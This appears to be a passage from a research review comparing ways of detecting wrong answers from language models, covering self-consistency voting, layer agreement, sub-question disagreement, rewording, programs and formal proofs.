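Xie and colleagues weighted the votes of 40 samples by internal consistency, testing four models on four sets of true-or-false questions. The improvements they report, 1.8% to 4.9%, match the gains over a single greedy response. Compared with plain self-consistency, the average gain for each model was 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points with ordinary step-by-step prompts, and 0.1 to 1.2 points with prompts that split the question into simpler ones. Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 labelled examples increased the gains to between 1.3 and 3.6 points. Weights learned on one set of logic problems worked almost as well on the other question sets.

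A simpler score that needs only the last layer did nearly as well. It weights each vote by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and it beat the version with equal layer weights in three of the eight averages.

Writing out reasoning made the layers agree less, even though it generally made the answers more accurate. Xie and colleagues found that the middle layers attend most to the question and the reasoning, while the later layers contribute most to the choice of answer. They suggest that a model can sometimes have the right answer in its middle layers and lose it in the later ones. Their evidence for this is indirect, but it would explain why disagreement between layers signals an error.

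Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, appear to find the opposite. They measured the share of tokens in each response whose predictions settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Responses with a higher share were more often right, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model variants and four benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each correlation uses only five points, the average accuracies of five groups of responses. Voting among the responses with the highest shares matched or beat self-consistency with about half the compute.

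The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues look only at the answer, while Chen and colleagues look at every token in the response. Common words such as "and" settle in earlier layers than the results of calculations, so a high share of late-settling tokens may mean that a trace contains more calculation and less filler. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers once it had appeared in the text. Layers may therefore agree on the answer partly because the trace has already stated it.

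### Two reasons for an early, stable answer

An answer can stay the same throughout a trace because the question is easy enough that any sensible reasoning leads to it, or because the model chose the answer before reasoning and then wrote steps to fit. The probability of the answer is high at every step in both cases, so probing can't distinguish them. On MMLU, 14% of the answers that Llama-2-70B never changed were wrong.

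In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 128 continuations from each of many points in a trace and measured how often they reached the trace's own answer. This is prefix consistency with many more cuts and continuations. They found that right answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and that models could commit to a wrong answer very early. Iwase and colleagues' averages are consistent with such cases, since 61.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong AIME answers recurred.

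Some correct answers are unstable because they are guesses. Bachmann and colleagues looked for correct traces whose continuations almost never reached the right answer unless they started very near the end of the trace. These made up 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces on AIME 2024 and none of Qwen3-32B's. Prefix consistency would give such answers little weight, which would lower its AUROC because the answers are correct, even though the reasoning behind them shouldn't be trusted.

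Cutting responses at different points and having the model continue gives some idea of how early a wrong answer becomes fixed. When GPT-OSS-20B continued its AIME responses from the 75% point, it repeated 42.6% of its wrong answers. From the 25% point, it repeated 17.1%. The rate for right answers fell less, from 87.8% to 73.0%. For this model and benchmark, the first quarter of the response seldom fixes a wrong answer.

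Fresh samples can help to separate the remaining cases. If the model reaches the same answer from every cut and in most fresh samples, the question leads it there, through either an easy solution or a shared misconception, and neither signal distinguishes the two. If the model reaches the answer from every cut but rarely in fresh samples, something early in that trace has fixed it. For example, a model that expands 3(x − 2) as 3x − 2 in its first line will keep arriving at 26/3 unless it notices the mistake, so prefix consistency will be high. Fresh samples start before the mistake, and if most of them expand the bracket correctly, a plain vote will return 10.

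## Does answering by a second route catch more errors than resampling?

ResampIing asks the same question in the same words each time, so if that wording tends to lead a model to a wrong answer, most samples will repeat it. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question directly and then again through a fixed series of sub-questions. If the two final answers differ, the system replies "I don't know", which they call disagreement-based abstention.

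One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands), their capitals, and the northernmost of those capitals. Suppose a model answers "the Netherlands" directly, but when it works through the sub-questions it picks Berlin, which is slightly further north than Amsterdam. Its second answer is then Germany, and the system abstains because the two answers differ. If the model had wrongly picked Amsterdam in the last step, both answers would have been the Netherlands and the system would have returned the wrong answer.

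The sub-answers are an intermediate representation, like a program's output, but they come from a second response. The model generates them without access to its first trace, so it can't copy that trace's conclusion as it can in re-elicitation. A mismatch can therefore reveal an error that the first trace and answer share, but it no longer means that the first trace contradicted its own answer.

Madhwal and colleagues tested two versions. In the assistive version, the model answers all the sub-questions in a single response. In the incremental version, it gets each sub-question in a separate request, with earlier answers filled in and the original question left out. They tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.1, without access to documents or search, on 1,433 questions from six benchmarks whose questions require several facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged whether answers matched each other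 and the reference answer.

### How well disagreement finds errors

The main measure in the study is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives results for the assistive version with three models of different sizes. The last row is for a system that never answers. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the model's error rate e, so its F1 is 2e/(1 + e).

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B F1 | Qwen3-8B AUROC | Llama-3.3-70B F1 | Llama-3.3-70B AUROC | GPT-5.1 F1 | GPT-5.1 AUROC |
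|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CRAG | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| FRAMES | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Mintaka | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
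| Never answering, average | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Qwen3-8B has the highest F1 scores, but only because it gets 75% to 88% of the questions wrong. A system that never answered would score just as well. The F1 improvement over never answering is 0.09 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. A high error rate doesn't inflate AUROC in this way, and by that measure disagreement predicts errors better than chance for all three models.

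Disagreement also had a higher F1 than asking the model "Are you sure?" in 17 of these 18 combinations. For each model, the incremental version's average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the assistive version's, so hiding the original question did not help.

### What changes as models grow

Madhwal and colleagues argue that agreement becomes a stronger sign of correctness in larger models. As evidence, they divide the number of correct direct answers that the second route repeats by the number that it doesn't. On Mintaka, this ratio is 2.2 for Qwen3-8B, 4.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and 42 for GPT-5.1.

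A likely reason is that a model which knows the relevant facts reaches the same answer by either route, while a weaker model is often right by only one. Stronger models have also become better at combining facts without writing out steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without writing out steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combine two facts and 34% of those that combine three.

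However, the ratio leaves out wrong answers, which larger models also repeat more often. The next table shows this for MuSiQue, using the published ratios, recall and agreement rates to estimate how often correct and wrong answers reappear. Its last two columns are likelihood ratios.

| Model | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
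| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 9% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 15% | 4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 2 | 0.3 |

For GPT-5.1, a match is weaker evidence of a right answer than it is for the smaller models, and a mismatch is stronger evidence of an error. FRAMES and Mintaka show the same difference between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.1. On MuSiQue, a matching answer from GPT-5.1 is still right about 70% of the time, compared with about 35% for Qwen3-8B, because GPT-5.1 is right far more often overall.

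The two routes may also differ less for GPT-5.1. It ran at a medium reasoning setting even when Madhwal and colleagues asked the question directly, so it could have broken the question into parts on its own.

### Comparison with seven samples

Madhwal and colleagues compared their method with self-consistency in two ways. In the first, the model answers the direct question seven times, and the system abstains unless at least four answers agree. On MuSiQue, this rule flagged 5% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers and 26% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, while the assistive version of their method flagged 59% and 66%. The vote had somewhat higher precision, at 0.86 against 0.75 for GPT-5.1 and 0.85 against 0.83 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

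The paper says its method has four to five times the recall of self-consistency. But in its example, Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, recall is only twice as high, at 0.91 against 0.46. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the ratio ranges from 1.4 to about 12 across four benchmarks. For Llama-3.3-70B on Bamboogle it is 45, because self-consistency flagged only 2% of the errors.

The four-of-seven rule is a weak version of self-consistency because it accepts a wrong answer even when three of the seven samples contradict it. The rule is especially weak if a model's errors are concentrated, and Althoubi found that reasoning concentrates them.

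The second comparison is fairer. It uses vote share as the score, so it can measure AUROC and try every threshold. The best threshold for F1 was always six or seven out of seven. These are averages over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue:

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Seven samples | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Second route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
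| Qwen3-32B | Seven samples | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | Second route | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Seven samples | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Second route | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Seven samples | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Second route | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Most of the fourfold or fivefold advantage disappears. The second route has a higher F1 for three of the four models, but the AUROCs are close except for Llama-3.3-70B. The differences for the two Qwen models could easily be chance, because Qwen3-8B answered only about 80 of the 698 questions correctly and the study gives no confidence intervals. F1 is also a poor measure for these two models, since abstaining on every question would score 0.94 for Qwen3-8B and 0.91 for Qwen3-32B.

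For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the only frontier model in this comparison, self-consistency did better on every measure except precision. This is some evidence against the argument that a second route is most useful as a check on the strongest models.

The result for Llama-3.3-70B is much clearer. At its best threshold, self-consistency missed 45% of the errors, while the second route missed 12%. Even if the second route caught every error self-consistency caught, it must have caught nearly three quarters of the ones self-consistency missed. Combining the two signals might therefore work well for this model, but Madhwal and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't report how well disagreement between the two routes separates right answers from wrong ones when all seven samples agree.

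The three methods use similar numbers of tokens. Including the direct answer, the assistive version used 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer alone, the incremental version 5.89 times and self-consistency 6.51 times. Most of these are input tokens. The assistive version generated 505 tokens per question, and self-consistency generated 810. Which method is cheaper depends on how a provider charges for input, particularly when a prompt repeats text the provider has already processed. The incremental version is also likely to be slower, because each sub-question has to wait for the previous answer.

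### Help from the sub-questions

The second route has an advantage over self-consistency. Gemini-2.5-Flash or another strong model prepared the sub-questions, and Madhwal and colleagues checked every set by hand so that a bad plan couldn't cause a disagreement. As a result, a weak model gets a correct plan it might not have produced itself. The assistive prompt also includes a few worked examples, which the direct prompt doesn't.

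The assistive prompt made some models much more accurate. On Bamboogle, Llama-3.3-70B answered 45.5% of questions correctly when asked directly and 72.4% with the prompt. Averaged over the three benchmarks in the second comparison, accuracy rose by 13 to 16 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and the two Qwen models, and by about 2 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The second route had a higher AUROC than self-consistency for every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro, for which it was lower. Part of the advantage may come from comparing a weak answer with a better one, though four models are too few to establish a cause. If so, returning the second answer would often be more useful than abstaining.

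In practice, a model would usually have to write the sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write them and judged 103 of 120 sets (86%) valid. They didn't repeat the error-detection tests with these sets. If every invalid set caused a mismatch, and invalid sets were equally common for right and wrong answers, GPT-5.1's AUROC on MuSiQue would fall from 0.72 to about 0.69. The drop could be larger with models that write worse sub-questions.

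### When both routes are wrong

Madhwal and colleagues report that the direct answer and the answer reached through sub-questions were both wrong in about 67% of the disagreements they analysed for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. In one case, GPT-5.1 gave the area of the most populous city in Punjab as 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through sub-questions, while the reference answer was 310 km². Abstaining was right in this case because neither route produced the correct answer. With GPT-5.1, only the sub-question answer was right in 15% of disagreements and only the direct answer was right in 18%, so switching to the sub-question answer would have slightly reduced accuracy.

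The 67% may include questions where both routes gave the same wrong answer. For GPT-5.1 on FRAMES, the published percentages require at least 101 cases, but the model's two answers differed on about 61 of the 293 questions. The precision reported elsewhere in the study implies that the direct answer was right in about a third of those disagreements.

On CRAG, GPT-5.1 repeated about 60% of its wrong answers when it used the second route. Comparing the two answers can't detect these errors, just as resampling can't detect self-consistent ones. Asking "Are you sure?" worked better on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.67 for comparing the two answers, and used only 1.26 times the tokens of a direct answer. Abstaining when either check failed raised the AUROC to 0.81, so the model sometimes expressed doubt about an answer it gave by both routes.

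### Sub-answers or just a different prompt?

Asking through sub-questions also changes the wording of the prompt, and the new wording alone might expose unstable answers. Madhwal and colleagues didn't include a reworded question as a control. Other studies have found that changing the input without adding intermediate answers can beat resampling.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this with charts in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. A program drew the same data in eight styles, and three models that accept images answered the same question about each version. The share of matching answers across the eight styles was a better error signal than the share across eight samples on one version. AUROC rose by an average of 0.102 (95% confidence interval 0.083 to 0.121), with gains of 0.061 to 0.157 for individual models. Only Llama-3.3-70B gained as much from sub-questions.

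The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching between two plotting programs, matplotlib and plotly, raised the rate of disagreement by 10 percentage points, while the next most important factor raised it by 4. A software fault had made an earlier run draw every chart in matplotlib, although colours, fonts and other details still varied. In that run, redrawing the charts had an AUROC 0.054 lower than resampling.

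Khanbayov and Kurban also derive when agreement can guarantee a right answer. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of a model's errors on any question, then no wrong answer can make up more than half of all its answers to a question, and any answer with a larger share must be right. This guarantee applies to the model's true answer rates, which eight answers only estimate. If all the errors on a question are the same, no level of agreement guarantees a right answer. Among the cases they checked where the most common answer was wrong, 27% to 31% had errors that were all the same. A new chart style or a set of sub-questions can therefore help in such cases only if it keeps the errors from all being the same.

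Those results came from synthetic charts and models from 2024 and early 2025, but rewording has a similar effect on text. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six sampled answers to one wording of a question with one answer to each of six wordings. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, using six wordings raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.756 to 0.803. Twelve samples of one wording reached 0.801, so rewording helped about as much as doubling the number of samples. The benefit depended on the model's training. With twelve samples and a different measure of spread, six wordings raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the version without chat training.

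Varied prompts also helped in proof checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve different prompts gave more accurate verdicts than the best single prompt repeated twelve times. The varied prompts directed the model to different aspects of a proof, so they differed in more than wording.

*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) gives the closest comparison between sub-questions and rewording. It tested three image-and-text models on six benchmarks. One check compared the model's direct answer with its answers to four paraphrases of the question, and another compared it with an answer the same model worked out from sub-answers. The table shows each check's average error score, which is roughly the percentage of answers it misclassified as right or wrong.

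| Model | Paraphrases | Sub-answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Idefics2-8B | 36.4 | 30.8 |
| InternVL1.5-25.5B | 32.0 | 26.8 |

Sub-answers did better than paraphrases for the two stronger models. But nearly all of InternVL's improvement came from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, where the score fell from 52.9 with paraphrases to 23.8 with sub-answers. On the other five benchmarks, the averages were 27.8 for paraphrases and 27.4 for sub-answers. The Idefics2 results are better evidence that sub-answers help, since they did better on five of the six benchmarks. No study has made this comparison for the text questions and newer models that Madhwal and colleagues used.

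Sub-answers can also cause false alarms, because a model can get the final answer right without getting the intermediate facts right. When asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the right date directly. With sub-questions, it named the wrong artist and gave that person's birth date. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, describes a kind of shortcut that is one possible explanation. A model that has seen the subject and the answer together in its training data can give the answer without using the fact that connects them.

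Such cases may be common with charts. Khanbayov and Kurban asked models separately for the values needed to answer each question, and the models got at least one value wrong about 80% of the time. The models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 62% of those cases. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't check how reliable these separate questions were, so some of the apparent misreadings may come from the way they asked.

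## Is agreement with a program or formal model independent evidence?

When a model answers by writing a program, the program and its output always agree, because a computer runs the code exactly as written. This rules out slips like working out x = 10 and returning 8, but not errors like the bad expansion, since a program that solves 3x − 2 = 24 will print 26/3 every time. To catch those errors, we have to compare the program's output with an answer the model reached in some other way, such as in its trace. The comparison helps only if the two answers don't share mistakes.

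Early work on programs measured their effect on vote share instead. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, had four models solve five sets of problems, once by reasoning in text and once by writing Python. They drew ten samples per problem and used vote share as the confidence score. They then sorted the answers into buckets B₁ to B_M by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a bucket's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bucket's size:

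$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Programs had the lower error in all ten comparisons with OpenAI's models and in five of ten with Llama 2. When gpt-3.5-turbo counted objects in a list, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.03. Programs still did better with the OpenAI models after Kabra and colleagues controlled for accuracy, so more accurate answers explain only part of the difference. With Llama 2 there was no clear effect. Kabra and colleagues compared votes over programs with votes over text, but didn't test whether a mismatch between a program's answer and a text answer reveals that an answer is wrong.

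### From a problem to a program

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, use a toy problem in which Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must sit to the left of Bob, and Cy can't have chair 1. With a, b and c for their chairs, a model can translate this into constraints:

$$a,b,c\in\{1,2,3\},\quad a,b,c\ \text{all different},\quad a<b,\quad c\neq 1$$

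A solver such as Z3 then searches for values that satisfy every constraint, or shows that none exist. The model could also write a Python program that goes through the six possible seatings and prints the first one that fits. There are two solutions, because Ann always gets chair 1 and Bob and Cy can take chairs 2 and 3 in either order.

In principle, the model only translates the problem and the solver does the rest. Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B to see whether this happens in practice. The problems, 100 from each of four benchmarks, involved scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends across a city, solving logic puzzles and rearranging blocks. The models wrote either Python or a language for a dedicated solver. Most prompts told the model to let the program solve the problem.

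In 85% of the traces, the model did some of the solver's work anyway by trying out or eliminating values. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces, the model reached a complete answer before writing the program. Amonkar and colleagues regard this as wasted effort, but it is useful for error detection because a single response then contains two answers to compare.

### Where the program gets its answer

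The comparison's value as evidence depends on how much of the program's answer comes from the trace. Amonkar and colleagues had another model, Gemma 4 31B, sort the programs into four kinds, and its labels matched reference labels in 57 of 60 test cases. The table illustrates each kind with a hypothetical trace that puts Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1, 2 and 3. The last column covers cases in which the trace's answer was wrong.

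| Program | In the seating problem | Programs that ran | Right when the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints 1, 2, 3 without computing anything | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Cy in chair 3 and searches for the other two | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches all seatings but tries 1, 2, 3 first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches all seatings without using the trace's answer | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

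Agreement with a hardcoded program is no use as an error signal, because the program prints an answer the model wrote into it instead of computing one. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B worked out in its trace that a traveller should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, reach the Presidio at 11:15 and meet Robert there until 1:15. Its program only printed sentences describing this schedule. Amonkar and colleagues were able to compare 45 hardcoded programs with the trace, and 44 of them printed exactly the trace's answer.

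Hardcoding was rare, and 40 of the 47 cases came from GPT-OSS-120B planning visits in Python. Warning the model against it cut those 40 cases to zero with the first wording and to one with the second. But the number of partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second, so the model sometimes still took the order of the visits from its trace. Checking whether a program just prints a fixed answer therefore isn't enough to establish that it's independent.

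### What a match with an independent program is worth

Independent programs printed the same answer as the trace in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases that could be compared (about 87%). When the trace's answer was wrong, 37 of 84 programs (44%) printed the same wrong answer. A match is therefore only moderate evidence that the answer is right, since matches are about half as common for wrong answers as they are overall.

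A mismatch would have flagged the other 47 wrong answers (56%). In 27 of those cases the program's output was right, so returning it would also have corrected the error. In the remaining 20, the trace and the program gave different wrong answers.

We can't calculate how often matching answers are wrong, because Amonkar and colleagues compared outputs and checked the trace's answers on different numbers of responses. For DeepSeek's meeting schedules, for example, they compared 95 answers and checked 99.

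A program can repeat an error without taking any values from the trace. If a model misreads the seating problem and puts Ann to the *right* of Bob, it will probably make the same mistake in its reasoning and in the program, where it writes a > b. The solver will then return a wrong seating even though its search is correct. The model also writes the program after the trace, so an interpretation from the trace can end up in the code. In one scheduling problem, Frank didn't want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS-120B considered whether this meant that the meeting had to end by 9:30, found that 9:00 to 9:30 suited everyone, and then made the 9:30 limit a constraint "to be safe". The answer was right and the judge labelled the program independent, but a wrong interpretation would have affected both the trace's answer and the program's.

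Mismatches can also occur when both answers are right. In the seating problem, the trace might put Cy in chair 3 while the solver puts Cy in chair 2. Of the 147 mismatches with independent programs, at most 47 involved a trace answer known to be wrong. The others include program errors and pairs of different valid answers, which the published counts don't separate. For such problems, it would be better to check whether the trace's answer satisfies the program's constraints than whether it matches the one solution the program printed.

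### Hiding the values from the model

To stop models from solving the problem in their traces, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in the scheduling and visit-planning problems with placeholders such as Person1 and T3, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. Tokens spent on solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, although the confidence interval (−0.5 to 5.9) includes zero. GPT-OSS-120B's visit-planning programs in Python improved most, from 66% to 82% correct, partly because the model could no longer copy wrong answers from its trace into them. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, mostly because it had to write code for values it couldn't see.

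Placeholders don't directly make agreement more informative, because they usually leave no answer in the trace to compare with the program's. A system would need a second response in which the model solves the original problem in text. A match would then be better evidence than it is now, because the program couldn't contain a value copied from the text answer, and the model would have written the program without seeing the text solution's trace. Both responses would still come from the same model reading the same constraints, so a misreading could affect both. Amonkar and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Testing it would help explain the 37 shared wrong answers, because errors from the trace should become less common, while errors from the problem's wording should remain.

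### Programs written in a separate response

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did compare programs with answers from separate responses, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Beger and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write a program for the rule. In new conversations, they asked the same models to do three other things that allow a comparison:

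- judge whether further pairs of grids follow the rule (classification)
- make up a new pair that follows it (generation)
- find an input grid that would produce a given output (inversion)

The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with its own program on 400 public ARC puzzles and 50 new ones. The percentages for right answers are estimates derived from the models' published error rates, and the last column is the likelihood ratio for agreement.

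| Puzzles | Task | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Classification | 85.8% | 94% | 10.0% | 9 |
| Public | Generation | 73.4% | 88% | 28.0% | 3 |
| Public | Inversion | 77.3% | 84% | 35.9% | 2 |
| New | Classification | 61.1% | 78% | 15.1% | 5 |
| New | Generation | 37.8% | 66% | 19.4% | 3 |
| New | Inversion | 31.9% | 49% | 15.3% | 3 |

A program can disagree with a wrong judgement without capturing the rule, so the classification results may be less impressive than they look. A program with the wrong rule will usually produce a grid that differs from the one in the pair, and so reject the pair. About 71% of the pairs were invalid, and in roughly seven in eight of their mistakes on the public puzzles, the models accepted an invalid pair. A broken program would disagree with nearly all of those mistakes.

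Generation and inversion are better tests, because a wrong answer matches only if the program turns one specific grid into another. On the public puzzles, programs matched 28% and 36% of the wrong answers, so models often applied the same wrong rule in both responses. On the new puzzles, programs matched fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. Only 6% to 25% of the programs for those puzzles were correct, depending on the model, so a mismatch often meant the program was wrong.

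Beger and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, restricted to programs that pass the puzzle's own examples. On the public puzzles, these programs agreed with 99.1% of right answers and 21.1% of wrong ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. It's a less useful measure of error detection, because a fully correct program always disagrees with a wrong answer, and someone using the system wouldn't know which programs are correct.

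They also tested whether giving the model different tasks exposes more failures than repeating the same task. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test once, five different tasks revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times. Without the generation task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so most of the advantage depends on that task. They detected the failures with correct reference programs, not by comparing the model's answers with each other.

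### Different constraints with the same verdict

When a question needs only a yes or no from the solver, such as whether any valid seating exists, agreement is weak evidence that the model translated the problem correctly. If the model leaves out the rule about Cy, the solver still reports that a seating exists, but it would now accept a seating with Cy in chair 1.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied translations that give the same verdict as a reference version but have a different meaning. To detect the difference, they used Z3 to compare the two sets of constraints. If A is the model's version and A* the reference, the two are equivalent when neither of these has a solution:

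$$A\wedge\neg A^{*}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A^{*}\wedge\neg A$$

Without the rule about Cy, the seating with Cy, Ann and Bob in chairs 1, 2 and 3 satisfies A but not A*, so the first expression has a solution and the translation is wrong.

Of 950 real translations by language models, 260 had the same verdict as the reference but weren't equivalent to it. The verdict alone can't separate these from correct translations, so its AUROC is 0.5. Self-consistency over five samples reached 0.863, and a 27-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues had trained on labelled translations reached 0.961. These figures are for detecting errors in the translation, not in the answer. If the question asks only for the verdict, all 260 faulty translations match the reference answer.

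The trained model's advantage mostly disappeared when Singh and colleagues measured final answers. When the model chose among five translations, accuracy was slightly lower than with a plain vote over all five. In a larger system that could also request more translations, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 76.8%, but voting accounted for 9.3 of the 11.3 percentage points. Voting on the translations themselves is also unreliable. In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a majority vote chose an adequate translation in 76.3% of 152 cases where the candidates weren't all equivalent.

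### Asking for a proof of the answer

A formal check can also start from the model's answer and try to prove it. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, compared this with majority voting, using Google's Minerva models and Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. For each solution, it translates the problem and the solution's answer into a formal statement, and sketches a proof. It makes ten attempts at this.
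3. Isabelle's automated tools fill in the details of the proof and check it.
4. The system discards statements whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. It also discards statements that the model judges to be bad translations.
5. The solutions with a verified proof vote on the answer. If there are none, all the solutions vote.

In one problem, a herd of camels (two humps each) and dromedaries (one hump each) has 180 heads and 304 humps, and the task is to find the number of dromedaries. The formal statement to prove is that d = 56 if c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304. A solution that gave 124, the number of camels, would require a proof that d = 124, and no such proof exists. Majority voting got this problem wrong and the formal check got it right.

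A proof can catch errors that a comparison of trace and answer would miss. If a model drops the parentheses in 3(x − 2) = 24, its trace can lead consistently to x = 26/3, but no valid proof can derive that answer from the original equation. If the model also drops the parentheses in the formal statement, writing 3x − 2 = 24, the proof will succeed despite the error.

Zhou, Staats and colleagues improved on majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain with Lean, another proof assistant, on 630 competition-style problems. For the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, a vote over eight responses was right 52.9% of the time. Trying to prove each candidate answer, and voting only if every attempt failed, raised accuracy to 55.6%. A prover that considered all the candidates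 together reached 59.8%, but it could also propose new answers, so some of that gain may come from solving problems rather than checking answers.

Neither study gave majority voting extra samples to make up for the computation spent on translations and proofs. Lin and colleagues also used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to translate the problems, so their results don't show how well Qwen3.5-0.8B could check itself.

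A failed proof is weak evidence of an error. In a separate test with three openly available translation models, Lin and colleagues always included the right answer among the candidates, yet Lean accepted a proof for only 46% of the formal statements. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that a proof may fail because the answer is wrong, the translation is poor, or the prover ran out of time.

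A successful proof is stronger evidence, but its value depends on the translation being correct. In one of Lin and colleagues' problems, the task is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. When a problem has a single answer, two provable answers show that the translation is wrong. This happened for 5.4% of the statements, or about 12% of those for which Lean accepted any proof. The real share of bad translations is probably higher, because a wrong statement can also have just one provable answer. *ReForm* (2025) also found errors of meaning in human-written formal statements, affecting 16.4% of them in one benchmark and 38.5% in another.

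### Changing the problem to separate the errors

If the same model writes an answer and the check on it, the check may contain the same mistake. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a task that requires choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always chose equal numbers. A specification generated separately to test the program contained the same faulty calculation, so the program passed.

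Their solution is to have the model solve a related problem that calls for a different method, then check whether the two solutions are consistent. One way is to reverse the question. Instead of solving 3(x − 2) = 24, a model could be given x = 26/3 and asked for the value of 3(x − 2). If it subtracts first, it gets 3 × 20/3 = 20, and the mismatch with 24 reveals the error. If it expands the bracket incorrectly again, it gets 24 and the error stays hidden. The reversed question therefore helps only if it leads the model to avoid the original mistake.

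Another way is to ask for every valid answer instead of one. In the seating problem, a complete list would contain both solutions, so the order of Bob and Cy wouldn't cause a false alarm. Dai and colleagues also require that each wrong solution to the original problem match only one wrong solution to the new one, so two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to agree.

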